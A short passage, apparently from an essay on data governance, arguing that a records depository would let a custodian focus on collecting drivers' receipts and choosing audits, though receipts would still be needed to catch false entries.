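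A depository would make the custodian's job much smaller. The custodian would not have to request files from the company or worry about how many drivers had joined. It could concentrate on collecting receipts and deciding which questions deserved an audit. It would still need the receipts to expose false entries, because a depository would preserve those along with the true ones.
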